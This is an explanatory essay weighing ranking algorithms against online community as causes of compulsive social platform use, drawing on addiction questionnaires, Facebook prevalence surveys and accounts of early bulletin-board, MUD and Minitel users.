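# Ranking algorithms or online community: what causes compulsive use of social platforms

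## Two suspected causes and how evidence could tell them apart

Compulsive use of a social platform is use that a person has tried and failed to limit and that harms sleep, work, study or relationships. A common explanation is that platforms rank feeds to hold people's attention. A rival explanation is the appeal of replies, status and company at any hour. People could find these online in the 1980s, decades before social platforms made ranking central to their feeds.

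Researchers more often call compulsive use "problematic use". The Hungarian study *Prolonged social media use is not fundamentally problematic* describes it as a loss of control together with worse functioning at work, at school or in relationships, and researchers measure it with symptom scales. Heavy use means spending many hours on a platform, whether or not the person wants to spend fewer. *Problematic social media use and academic attainment in physical education undergraduates* gives the example of a student who spends a lot of time on social media for coursework, a job, sport and distant friends, without harm. Another student might spend half as long but take all of that time from sleep, despite having tried several times to stop. The self-control gap is the difference between how much people use a platform and how much they would choose in advance to use it.

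### What each explanation blames

Engagement is whatever a platform can count, such as time spent, clicks, likes, replies and return visits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines it as any score based only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Engagement ranking orders the posts in each user's feed by how much engagement a model predicts each post will get from that user. According to *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users steer themselves, most social platforms train classifiers to estimate whether a user will click, watch or comment, and rank posts mainly on those estimates.

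The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting what the user will respond to. In the simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), such a feed still favours prolific accounts, because it divides a user's attention among followed accounts in proportion to how much each one posts.

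The case against ranking usually starts from money. Platforms sell attention to advertisers, and a paper on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes companies tuning their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those are the quantities they can sell. But the argument doesn't depend on greed, and is probably stronger without it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while wishing somebody would move the bowl. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it. They model the user as two selves, an impulsive one that takes the next item whenever it appeals and a forward-looking one that had planned to stop at some point. Engineers who treat behaviour as preference will serve the impulsive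 self while believing they are serving the forward-looking one. Unlike the host, they can also search an immense stock of posts for whatever a user finds hardest to put down. If this is right, better prediction can mean more unwanted use, even at a company that wants its users to be happy. The same model allows for the opposite result when the content is something people are glad to have consumed more of.

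The community explanation attributes compulsive use to the other people on a platform. An online community is a place where people post, reply and come to know one another, whether or not an algorithm ranks the posts. A bulletin board system (BBS) was a text service, common before and during the 1990s, where users posted messages and often chatted. A newsgroup was a public discussion on Usenet, a message network older than the web. In *Netnews*, Bellovin (2023) calls Usenet "arguably the first social network". A MUD, or multi-user dungeon, was a text-based world where many players talked and acted at once.

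Bulletin board systems (BBSs) could be close-knit. Callers to a BBS mostly lived near one another, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Social Media's Dial-Up Ancestor*, many operators held regular get-togethers in parks and bars, where a pseudonymous stranger might turn out to be the person who bagged your groceries. Driscoll (2022), in *A Prehistory of Social Media*, argues that these local networks foreshadowed later forums and social platforms.

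On the community view, people stay because a reply may arrive at any moment, because they have a reputation to maintain, and because someone is always online. None of these reasons depends on a ranking algorithm. Social platforms made recommendation algorithms a key part of their service only in the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, so anyone who lost control of their use of a 1980s bulletin board did so without one. The strongest version of this view predicts that a platform that turned off its ranking but kept its community would also keep most of its compulsive users.

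### Interface features and habit

People often include two other possible causes when they say "the algorithm". One is interface features, the parts of the product that deliver content or prompt the user to return, such as autoplay or notifications. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system together as addictive design. A separate Commission announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, concerns only the recommender.

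Interface features can be separated from ranking algorithms, since a chronological feed can scroll endlessly and a plain discussion forum can send notifications. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that companies use behavioural expertise to design interfaces, while the ranking itself mostly looks for patterns in behavioural data. Ranking also predicts engagement less well than its reputation suggests. Users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. The essay's explanation is that a good enough interface makes so many misses tolerable, which would mean that the interface is responsible for part of the effect usually attributed to ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the effect of a feature like autoplay depends on what it plays next, just as automatic refills do more harm with chips than with salad.

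A habit is behaviour that a familiar cue triggers with little deliberation, after much repetition. It need not be a problem. *Problematic Online Dating*, a review of research on dating apps, treats habitual use as something people can restrain when they need to, and warns against treating it as an illness. But a habit may outlast whatever caused it, which makes its cause harder to identify. Someone who has opened a ranked app whenever they stood in a queue for three years may keep opening it after the ranking is removed. In that case, an experiment lasting a few weeks would underestimate the ranking's effect.

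### Two switches, four versions

The cleanest test would vary ranking and community independently and try all four combinations. Familiar services roughly match each one, though real services mix their methods. A newspaper subscription has neither ranking nor community. A bulletin board has only community, and Google Discover, which recommends news articles to phone users, has only ranking. Facebook has both, and so does TikTok, where an algorithm chooses the videos and people comment on them.

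However, comparing those four services would reveal little about the cause, because any difference between their users could come from the device, the price or the medium. For example, a BBS caller in 1988 read text at a desk using a modem, while a TikTok user watches video on a phone. The ideal experiment would randomly assign people to four versions of one service and measure the same outcomes in all four.

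Even that has difficulties. People on a platform affect one another, so a user with a chronological feed would still read posts by friends who had learned what kinds of posts a ranked feed promotes. Researchers would have to assign whole groups of friends together. The two causes are also hard to vary independently. Facebook has ranked posts by a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Without other users, most of those signals would vanish. Ranking, in turn, determines which posts people see and therefore which ones get replies. Each cause plausibly strengthens the other, and any estimate of how much each contributes to compulsive use has to account for that.

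### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment went ahead and measured unwanted minutes, the daily time users spend beyond what they would have chosen in advance. The figures in this table are invented.

| Unwanted minutes a day (invented) | Ranking off | Ranking on |
|---|---|---|
| Community off | 5 | 20 |
| Community on | 15 | 45 |

Community alone adds 10 minutes to the baseline of 5, and ranking alone adds 15. People with both lose 45 minutes a day, 15 more than the 30 they would lose if the two effects added up. The extra 15 minutes are an interaction, which occurs when two causes together produce more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

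People with both lose 40 minutes more than people with neither. Switching off ranking lowers their figure from 45 minutes to 15, which removes 30 of the 40 extra minutes, or 75 per cent. Switching off community instead lowers it from 45 to 20, which removes 25 of the 40, or 62.5 per cent. The shares add up to 137.5 per cent because both calculations count the 15 interaction minutes, which disappear when either cause is switched off.

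Epidemiologists have known this pattern for a long time. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, use an illustration in which 35 of every 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos develop lung cancer, and 21 of those 35 cases need both exposures. Taking away smoking prevents 30 of the 35 cases, or 86 per cent; taking away asbestos prevents 25, or 71 per cent. (The paper prints 61 per cent for the second figure, a slip in the division.)

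People still expect the shares to total 100. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, traces this error through decades of public health work. One of her cases is a famous 1981 table of the causes of cancer whose entries add up to 97 per cent. When one of its two creators revised the table in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more". The sum can also fall short of 100. If people with both ranking and community lost only 25 minutes in the invented example, perhaps because chat and videos competed for the same free hour, removing ranking would end 50 per cent of the extra minutes and removing community 25 per cent. The shares would total 100 only if this group lost 30 minutes, in which case they would be 60 and 40 per cent.

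It is unclear what it would mean to call ranking "mainly" responsible, because with the original figures, removing either ranking or community ends more than half of the extra minutes. One can calculate shares that total 100 percent by adding the causes one at a time, but the shares depend on the order. If community comes first, as it did historically, it gets 10 minutes and ranking gets 30. If ranking comes first, it gets 15 and community gets 25. Averaging the two orders, a method that game theorists call the Shapley value, gives ranking 22.5 minutes and community 17.5. This is a fair way to divide the total, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing ranking, which would save 30 minutes for a user with community and 15 for a user without.

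The answer also changes with the population. Rothman and Greenland point out in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005) that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. If 90 per cent of people on ranked feeds also have community, switching ranking off saves them 28.5 minutes on average. If only 20 per cent do, it saves 18, even though ranking works the same way in both cases.

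Yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl, require both the right genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one strain and calls it genetic. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that diet causes it. Research on social platforms can go wrong in the same way, even when each study is right about what it measured. A survey in which everyone has a ranked feed will find that loneliness or temperament separates compulsive users from the rest, while an experiment that varies the feed among similar people will find that the feed does.

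### Three questions

Much of the argument over the algorithm runs together three questions that need different evidence.

The easiest question to answer is what raises time spent, because platforms log that time, but the answer is also the least informative about compulsion. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a longer session can mean that the user is enjoying better content or that the user's impulsive self is making more of the decisions, and an observer cannot tell which from session length alone.

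The causes of compulsive use are harder to work out, partly because a person either meets the definition or does not. If harm in the invented table begins at 30 unwanted minutes a day, and every user is exactly at the average, only people with both ranking and community cross the line. Removing either cause then ends all of the compulsive use, so each accounts for 100 per cent of it. If the line moves to 10 minutes and the minutes of use stay the same, each cause's share falls to zero, because removing either one alone still leaves these people above the line, at 15 or 20 minutes.

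Averages can completely hide an interaction between two causes. Pearce and Greenland describe a group of two people, one who falls ill from either of two exposures and one who falls ill only from both together. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill and both together make everyone ill, so the effects appear simply to add up. The figures would be the same if one person were sensitive only to the first exposure and the other only to the second. Even a perfect two-by-two experiment could therefore find no average interaction between ranking and community when some users were losing control only because they had both.

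Explaining the change since the 1990s takes history as well as mechanism. Online community already existed then, so it can account for a rise only if it reached more people or took up more of their day, and it may have done both. In an invented example, a BBS regular goes from 15 minutes a day to 45 on a ranked social platform. The whole rise followed the arrival of ranking, but half of it would not have happened without community. A neighbour who only read a newspaper in 1995 goes from 5 minutes to 45, and encounters ranking and community at the same time. How much of the overall change is due to ranking depends on how many people followed each path, which no experiment on present-day users can measure.

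Old cases of compulsive use on bulletin boards can show that ranking is not necessary for compulsive use, but not that ranking adds little to it now. As Rothman and Greenland stress, blocking a cause that is neither necessary nor sufficient may still prevent a substantial amount of disease.

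## How compulsive use is measured and how common it is

Researchers can't identify compulsive users from time logs alone, so they mostly have to ask people about themselves. Many of the questions they use were adapted from questions about gambling.

### The questionnaires

In the mid-1990s the American psychologist Kimberly Young adapted the criteria for pathological gambling into eight questions about internet use. *The Internet Process Addiction Test* (Northrup, Lapierre and colleagues, 2015) lists the topics they cover: preoccupation with the internet, spending more and more time on it, failed attempts to quit, irritability when cutting back, staying online longer than intended, putting an important relationship at risk, lying about use, and going online to escape problems. The usual threshold is five yes answers. *Validation of the Social Networking Activity Intensity Scale*, a study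 of middle school students in China, used that threshold to identify internet addicts. Young also wrote a longer Internet Addiction Test, with 20 items that people rate on a five-point scale.

Northrup and colleagues object that the internet is only a medium, and that people get hooked on particular online activities. They asked 270 heavy technology users most of Young's 20 questions separately for each activity. Scores on Young's general test correlated at 0.79 with problem web surfing but only 0.57 with problem social networking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Old figures for "internet addiction" are therefore a poor baseline for compulsive use of social platforms.

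The most common questionnaire today is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. According to *Development and Validation of the Social Network Addiction Scale (SNAddS-6S)*, its creators cut 18 items about Facebook to six and later replaced "Facebook" with a broader term. Each item covers one supposed component of addiction. *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) lists these as salience (how much the activity fills a person's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Only relapse (failed attempts to cut down) and conflict (damage to work or relationships) match the definition of compulsive use. *Prefrontal Control and Internet Addiction* (Brand, Young and Laier, 2014) identifies failed attempts at control as the criterion patients meet most often, but only one of the six Bergen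 items covers it.

The Social Media Disorder Scale, designed for teenagers, has nine yes-or-no questions and a threshold of six yes answers. *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis, M.D., M.P.H* (2025) cites a systematic review that found this scale and the short Bergen scale had the best validation data. Christakis is a paediatrician and a paid expert for the plaintiffs in a US lawsuit against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

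### How a keen user can score as an addict

The item on preoccupation can give the same score to children with and without a problem. *Problematic Social-Networks-Use in German Children and Adolescents* used a version in which children rate how often they feel preoccupied with online communication when they are offline, or fantasise about it, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). A girl who posts her band's songs might honestly answer "very often" because she spends every bus ride home wondering what people thought of the latest one. She would score the same 5 as a boy with a problem, who has stopped following lessons because he can't stop thinking about his messages.

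The remaining items may not correct the error. On Young's eight questions, the same girl might also spend more time online than she did last year, stay on longer than she meant to, log on to forget a bad day, and get irritable when she cuts back before exams. She would then have five yes answers, even though she has never failed to cut down, lied about her use or endangered a friendship.

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, reworded items from well-known social media scales to ask about spending time with friends in person. By that standard, many people would be classed as addicted to their friends. Christakis reasonably replies that nobody has checked whether the friend scale predicts the outcomes an addiction scale should predict. Scores for problematic social media use do correlate with anxiety (0.35) and depression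 (0.27) in a meta-analysis of 18 studies. But correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained, and they could arise if anxious people judge their own habits more harshly. The social media scales probably detect a real problem, but also flag a fair number of people who are merely enthusiastic users.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

According to the British Psychological Society, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly coined the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995, in satirical diagnostic criteria he posted to a psychology bulletin board.

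The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises only one behavioural addiction, gambling. It lists gaming as a condition for further study, and Christakis sits on a committee that is proposing to make it a full diagnosis. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, already includes gaming disorder. Neither manual recognises social media addiction, so researchers sometimes borrow the criteria for gaming. For example, *A psychometric approach to assessments of problematic use of online pornography* (Mennig, Tennie and Barke, 2020) adapted a gaming questionnaire for 700 users of social networks.

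A condition's absence from the psychiatrists' manual is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Christakis points out that Gamblers Anonymous started in 1957, but the manual had no entry for gambling until 1980 and didn't call it an addiction until 2013. The psychiatric association also describes "social media addiction" on its public website, though its manual has no such diagnosis.

Clinicians disagree too. In Scientific American's *Is social media addictive?*, the paediatrician Jenny Radesky treats addictive use as the severe end of a range of problematic use, while Bradley Zicherman, who treats young patients at Stanford, thinks the term "social media addiction" is now justified. Their views may differ less than they seem to, since both accept that some people lose control of their use.

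Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a greater stake in how problematic use is defined. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in a 2026 trial that problematic use, unlike clinical addiction, means "using something more than you feel good about" (Duffy, *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show*). That describes little more than a self-control gap. In 2019, Facebook's researchers had published a much stricter definition, which required significant harm to sleep, work or relationships.

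Gunschera and colleagues tested whether compulsive use resembles addiction in more than its symptoms. An influential theory holds that people addicted to a drug come to want it more and more without liking it more. The team measured wanting by how willing people were to do effortful tasks in exchange for time on an app. In the first experiment, 95 people worked for time on TikTok in one session and on Netflix in another. They wanted TikTok no more than Netflix, although the evidence for "no difference" was weak (the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one). They liked TikTok less, which produced a gap between wanting and liking, but the theory predicts a gap caused by stronger wanting.

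The second experiment compared 122 people who considered themselves addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. Participants worked to earn time on normal TikTok and on a version without colour or sound. Addicts would be expected to keep working for a reward even after it gets worse. The self-described addicts were no more persistent in this way than the control group, and scores on the Bergen scale were unrelated to any of the three signs of addiction the team looked for.

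These results count against the idea that compulsive TikTok use works like drug addiction, but I would not expect them to settle it.

People liked the grey, silent TikTok much less, yet even the control group remained willing to work for it. If ordinary users keep working for a version they like less, their behaviour is a poor benchmark for identifying addicts. The study also lacked a comparison with an established addiction, such as smokers working for cigarettes. *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites* (Ihssen and Wadsley, 2021) provides contrary evidence, finding that wanting, but not liking, predicted how often people checked social networks and how problematic their use was.

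In July 2026, JAMA Psychiatry published *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, an editorial by Huys and Orben on a study of Twitter. The study found that likes prompted more extra posting from people with symptoms of depression than from others. Huys and Orben note that a general loss of interests combined with a strong response to likes is what one would expect if likes were addictive. But the study did not measure addiction separately, and they cite the preprint by Gunschera and colleagues, of which Orben is a senior author, as counting against this reading.

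Gunschera and colleagues accept that people feel unable to control their use, but worry that treatments copied from drug addiction, such as complete abstinence, may not suit them.

### How many people are affected

*Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) reports a May 2018 survey of 20,505 US users, whose average age was 44.5. The researchers worked at Facebook, so they could match survey answers to activity logs, which outside researchers can rarely do. They classed people as problematic users if they reported serious harm, such as "very often" losing sleep because of Facebook, and also reported either little or no control over their time spent or strong concern about missing posts. After weighting, 3.1 per cent met both criteria.

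Cheng and colleagues call this an upper bound because stricter definitions require several kinds of harm. But it leaves out some people whose use could reasonably be called problematic, such as someone whose only complaint was that Facebook hurt their work "somewhat" rather than "greatly". People who felt fully in control of their use could still qualify, because concern about missing posts could count in place of loss of control. The survey had no question about failed attempts to cut down, but in the logs, problematic users were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts in the previous four weeks, which may reflect such attempts.

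In this sample, women spent 16 per cent more time on Facebook than men, but men were 1.4 times as likely to report problematic use. People under 25 were almost twice as likely to report it as older users, and people who had recently gone through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report it as those who had not.

The logs also provide evidence about the role of ranking. Problematic users spent 21.6 per cent more time on Facebook than similar users and sent 62.7 per cent more messages. They spent a 7.7 per cent smaller share of their time in the News Feed and a 17.9 per cent larger share on people's profiles. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the image of people trapped in hours of scrolling. The pattern favours the community explanation, but less than it first appears to, because a 7.7 per cent smaller share of a 21.6 per cent larger total is still roughly 12 per cent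 more time in the feed. Facebook in 2018 was also very different from a feed of short videos, so the findings may not apply to such feeds.

A later internal Facebook survey, which the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2021, put problematic use much higher, at 12.5 per cent of users worldwide, or more than 360 million people, and about 10 per cent in the United States, according to The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users*. The figure was about 25 per cent in India and the Philippines, according to ETCentric's *Research Highlights Effects of Social Media on Mental Health*.

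Meta replied that its survey was deliberately broad. Raychoudhury (2021), in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, explains that the later survey also covered guilt about social media use. Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) adds that some questions presumed a problem, such as how often people find it difficult to manage their time on Facebook, and that the samples were not designed to represent each country's users. Meta had an interest in a lower number, but these are standard criticisms of a survey. They especially weaken the estimate of 360 million, because it applies the survey's percentage to Facebook's entire user base.

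They don't show that 3.1 per cent is the true figure, however. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) reports that, according to lawyers suing Meta, the company's researchers also found "mild" problematic use among 55 per cent of Facebook users, and Meta left this finding out of its published research. Christakis describes the 55 per cent as "mild or moderate" cases, and puts severe cases in Meta's studies at 3 to 12 per cent. He compares this with 5 to 13 per cent in a meta-analysis covering 32 nations. If most users have mild problems and a few have severe ones, estimates of prevalence depend heavily on how severe a problem must be before researchers count it.

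Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarises a survey of 380 US Instagram users by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood. Eighteen per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5 per cent substantially agreed, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. That 2 per cent is about eight people, and the average age was 44, so the study is weak evidence of how common the problem is among teenagers. The gap between 18 and 2 per cent is better evidence that users overestimate their addiction, although some of those who "somewhat agreed" may have used the word loosely.

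Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage contributes to the gap. In three years of US news, they found 4,383 articles with the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit". They then prompted some of the 824 users in a second sample to think of their use as an addiction. Those users felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The surveys also measure sense of control, so thinking of use as an addiction could affect their results. Cheng and colleagues found that problematic users were 2.1 times as likely to have seen posts about social media or phone addiction, though people who are already worried may read more about it.

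### Whether compulsive use has risen

The World Health Organization's European school survey provides some of the better evidence that problematic use has risen. Among children aged 11, 13 and 15, the share with problematic use on the Social Media Disorder Scale rose from 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2022.

The scale stayed the same, so a new questionnaire can't explain the increase. The increase could reflect a shift in every child's score rather than a dramatic worsening in a small group. If scores followed a bell curve, raising every child's score by a quarter of a standard deviation would lift the share above a fixed threshold from 7 to 11 per cent.

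Ranked feeds of short videos spread rapidly in those four years, but the pandemic also closed schools and moved friendships online, so the ranking and community explanations fit about equally well. If Anderson and Wood are right about labels, more talk of addiction could also have raised the scores of children whose behaviour hadn't changed.

Comparisons with the 1990s are even harder. Smartphones let people use online communities in bed and in class, whether or not an algorithm ranked the posts. Wider access raises the share of the population that uses platforms compulsively, even if no platform changes. For example, if the rate of compulsive use among users stays at 5 per cent while users grow from 20 to 80 per cent of the population, compulsive users grow from 1 to 4 per cent of the population.

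Surveys of compulsive use are hard to compare over time because researchers moved from asking about the internet to asking about Facebook and then about social media in general. Estimates for internet addiction alone ranged from 0.8 per cent in Italy to 26.7 per cent in Hong Kong, which Brand and colleagues attribute partly to culture and partly to the lack of a standard test or threshold. With such a wide range, comparing different pairs of surveys can suggest either a rise or a fall. Facebook's own surveys seem to show problematic use in the United States tripling from 3.1 to about 10 per cent within a few years, but the company also changed its definition in that time.

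## Compulsive use on bulletin boards, newsgroups and messaging apps

By the mid-1990s, psychologists were surveying people who felt unable to get off the internet. Most of them favoured chat rooms, MUDs, newsgroups or bulletin boards. None of these services selected messages for individual readers, so these early cases can show whether people lose control of their use without ranking algorithms.

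### Surveys of volunteers

Kimberly Young began her research after a friend complained that she could not get her husband off the internet. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Has surfing the 'Net become a preoccupation?* (1997), Young posted a survey at the University of Rochester, at other local institutions and on newsgroups, and found 30 or 40 replies in her inbox the next morning. People wrote to her about nearly divorcing, losing jobs and failing out of school.

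She used her eight questions to class 396 people as dependent and 100 as non-dependent. The dependents spent an average of 38.5 hours a week online, against 4.9 hours for the non-dependents. When she asked what they used most, 35 per cent of the dependents named chat rooms, 28 per cent MUDs, 15 per cent newsgroups and only 7 per cent the web. So more than three quarters favoured a service that consisted mainly of other people talking. Chou and Hsiao (2000) report in *Internet addiction, usage, gratification, and pleasure experience* that the non-dependent group mostly used the internet to look things up.

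Young's published article reports 596 valid responses, but its 396 dependents and 100 non-dependents total 496. *Net Addiction*, a New York Times article published two years earlier (Belluck, 1996), reported that Young had questioned 496 heavy users, so 596 is probably a misprint. If so, dependents made up 80 per cent of the sample, not 66 per cent.

Neither percentage is a reliable measure of how common the problem was, because people chose whether to answer, and those who worried about their internet use had the most reason to. Recruiting on newsgroups also attracts people who read them, which probably inflates the 15 per cent. Recruitment alone seems less likely to explain such a large difference between the two groups' favourite services, unless the groups came to the survey by different routes. Young's comparison suggests that conversation in chat rooms held people's attention better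 than reference material did, but the web of the mid-1990s had nothing like a modern ranked feed, so the comparison doesn't show how either would compare with TikTok.

Viktor Brenner, a doctoral student in psychology, put a 32-item true-or-false questionnaire on the web. According to the University at Buffalo, 408 people visited the site in the first 30 days, but Brenner got only 185 valid surveys. After 90 days he had 563, from 25 countries. His respondents averaged 19 hours a week online. Forty per cent had more than once slept less than four hours because of the internet, and 55 per cent had been told they spent too much time online.

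In Chou and Hsiao's summary of Brenner's results, 85 per cent also said they had tried and failed to spend less time connected. This figure is hard to believe and may be a mistake. The average respondent scored only 11 out of 32, and it would be odd if far more people had failed to cut down than had ever heard a complaint. If correct, the figure would be striking evidence of compulsive use. Brenner concluded that the internet interfered unusually with other parts of life for a subgroup of users. He thought internet "addiction" seemed to exist, though the word might not be the most accurate one for excessive use.

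### Bulletin boards at Taiwanese universities

Chou and Hsiao recruited students directly instead of waiting for volunteers. In May and June 1998, they distributed 1,209 paper questionnaires in 26 departments at 12 Taiwanese universities and colleges, which they selected to cover a range of subjects and regions, and received 910 usable responses. Campus bulletin boards in Taiwan combined public discussion with live chat, and most students living in dormitories could use them for free.

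The students answered Young's eight questions and a longer scale that Chou and Hsiao had adapted from Brenner's. To count as an addict, a student had to meet Young's threshold of five yes answers and also score in roughly the top 10 per cent on the longer scale. Young's threshold was met by 125 students (13.7 per cent), but only 54 (5.9 per cent) met both criteria. The 5.9 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how common addiction was, because some students will be in the top 10 per cent even if nobody has a problem.

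Chou and Hsiao compared how many hours the two groups reported spending on each service. Internet Relay Chat (IRC) was a network of live chat rooms, and FTP was a way to transfer files.

| Hours a week | 54 addicts | 856 other students | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin boards | 17.7 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Web | 6.6 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Games | 5.5 | 1.9 | Yes |
| E-mail | 3.5 | 1.4 | Yes |
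| IRC | 2.8 | 0.8 | No |
| FTP | 1.7 | 1.9 | No |
| Newsgroups | 1.4 | 0.6 | No |

These hours are only a rough guide. The addicts' figures add up to 39 hours a week, but they reported a total of about 20 to 25. The other students' figures add up to 17 hours, but they reported 5 to 10. Students may have left a bulletin board open while doing something else, or guessed badly.

The addicts averaged more than three times as long on IRC as other students and more than twice as long on newsgroups, but their hours varied so much that a few extreme users could have produced most of the gap. With only 54 addicts, the survey could also easily have missed a real difference. Neither service was popular with Taiwanese students, perhaps because the campus boards already offered both discussion and chat.

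Chou and Hsiao then looked for the best predictors of a student's score on the longer addiction scale. The strongest was how much pleasure students said they got from using the internet, with a standardised weight of 0.45. This means that a student one standard deviation higher on pleasure would be expected to score 0.45 standard deviations higher on addiction, if the other measures stayed the same. Hours on bulletin boards came second, at 0.30. Being male, being satisfied with the internet and spending more time on e-mail each added a little. The final model left out hours on the web and on games, which added almost nothing once the other measures were included. It explained 47 per cent of the variation in scores.

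Time spent on the boards is a weaker predictor than its second place suggests. Each extra hour per week was associated with a score about half a point higher on a scale from 37 to 148. The addicts spent 11 more hours a week on the boards than the others, which corresponds to about 6 points, or a fifth of the 29-point gap between the groups' average scores.

Even some of that comes from how the scale works. Six of its 37 items are about hours of internet use, and another ten are about using the internet socially or depending on relationships there. As with other addiction scales, a keen user who had never wanted to stop could score points on many of these items.

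The survey also cannot show whether the boards caused students to lose control of their use, because each student answered only once. Students who were already bad at managing their time, or lonely after leaving home, may have gone to the boards because somebody was always there. A free connection in a dormitory bedroom could also have increased both board use and addiction scores. To separate these explanations, researchers would have had to give some students access at random, or at least measure the same students before and after they got it.

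The addicts reported some of the harm that defines compulsive use. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 8 (positive), they rated the internet's effect on their studies at 3.6 and its effect on routines such as meals, sleep and classes at 3.5, while the other students gave 5.0 and 4.4. But the addicts rated its effect on their friendships as positive, at 5.2, which was not significantly different from the other students' 5.6. One student told the researchers, "You know somebody is always out there, you are not alone."

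### What heavy users said about stopping

In *Internet Heavy Use and Addiction among Taiwanese College Students*, Chou (2001) followed up the earlier survey by interviewing 83 heavy users, including some addicts from that survey. She held the interviews in a chat room, partly because some students had refused earlier interviews for fear of losing time online.

One student played a MUD until six in the morning before a final exam, then decided to skip the exam and announced this in the game, where the other players applauded. The student became depressed and irritable when trying to stay away from the MUD, and by the following year had missed half a semester of classes. The student finally managed to stay away by killing off the character, which destroyed its weapons, powers and seniority. This was a considerable loss, because the student was one of the "gods" who ran the MUD. As far as a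 short interview can show, this was a clear case of compulsive use, and no ranked feed was involved.

MUDs are a less clear case for community as a cause, because they were often games as well. In the adventure versions, players collected wealth and experience to climb the ranks, and might have stayed up for the next level as much as for the company. LambdaMOO, a different kind of MUD, offers a partial test because it had no monsters to defeat or points to collect. People mostly talked, joked and built imaginary rooms. In The Village Voice's *It's a Mud, Mud, Mud, Mud World* (1994), the writer Erik Davis describes six weeks in which he stayed on LambdaMOO until his eyes hurt, lived on toast and chips, and nearly stopped working. Friends gave up calling because his modem kept the phone line busy. Davis attributes much of the appeal to getting an immediate response to his writing, which a freelance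 writer rarely gets. He stopped through necessity and an unusual effort of will, so he lost control for a summer at most.

One student in Chou's interviews said that a widespread outage, such as the power cuts after Taiwan's 1999 earthquake, caused no anxiety because it cut off the student's friends too. Being offline was upsetting only when the friends were still online. This is one person's report, but it is what the community explanation would predict. If the internet itself were the attraction, being offline should have been equally unpleasant in both cases.

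Other students tried to make stopping easier. During exam week, a group of roommates hid the computer's power cord in the room next door. When that failed, they agreed to fine one another about six US dollars for each use of the internet. The fines worked for a couple of days, and then the roommates stopped taking them seriously.

Fewer than 10 per cent of the 83 said they had tried to cut down, although most reported problems from their use and about half had disrupted sleep. (Elsewhere the article mentions ten people who gave up after several failed attempts, which would be 12 per cent.) A student who stays up until four every night and has never tried to stop does not meet a definition of compulsive use that requires failed attempts. That definition may be too strict, since some people might not try because they expect to fail. But most of these heavy users, whom Chou had sought out, were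 not clearly compulsive by that definition.

IRC had enough unhappy users to support a newsgroup, alt.irc.recovery. Rheingold, in *Real-time Tribes*, describes frequent confessions there from people who had neglected their local friends in favour of chat and then felt even lonelier when logged off. He thought the group's existence was evidence that a problem might exist, but that it was too early to draw conclusions about its dangers without systematic study of real cases. His caution is still reasonable, because a newsgroup for people in trouble can't show what fraction of all IRC users they were.

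### People who kept paying

Many early services charged by the hour, which gave people a reason to stop that today's free platforms do not, but some carried on anyway. The husband who prompted Young's research spent around 40 hours a week on America Online, an early internet provider, at $2.95 an hour. This came to about $500 a month, and the couple could not save for a home.

A large bill is evidence of a strong attraction, but not necessarily of a loss of control. In *Daily Life in Cyberspace*, Rheingold describes joining the WELL, a Californian discussion service, in 1985. It cost $3 an hour, and his first month's bill was over $100. He then asked whether he could run a discussion in exchange for a discount, which suggests that he wanted to pay less rather than use it less. A year later he was unwilling to give it up, even though it had caused a serious argument with his wife. He does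 not, however, describe trying to cut down. Chou interviewed a student who comes closer to compulsive use, who seriously considered cutting down whenever the phone bill arrived but never managed to.

France had the most extreme cases. In the 1980s the government gave away millions of Minitel terminals, which connected homes to information services over the telephone line. In *Telematique and Messageries Roses*, Michel Landaret, who ran an early trial service in Strasbourg, told Rheingold that his first "addict" spent 520 hours online in 30 days, more than 17 hours a day. The highest bill for two months was over $25,000.

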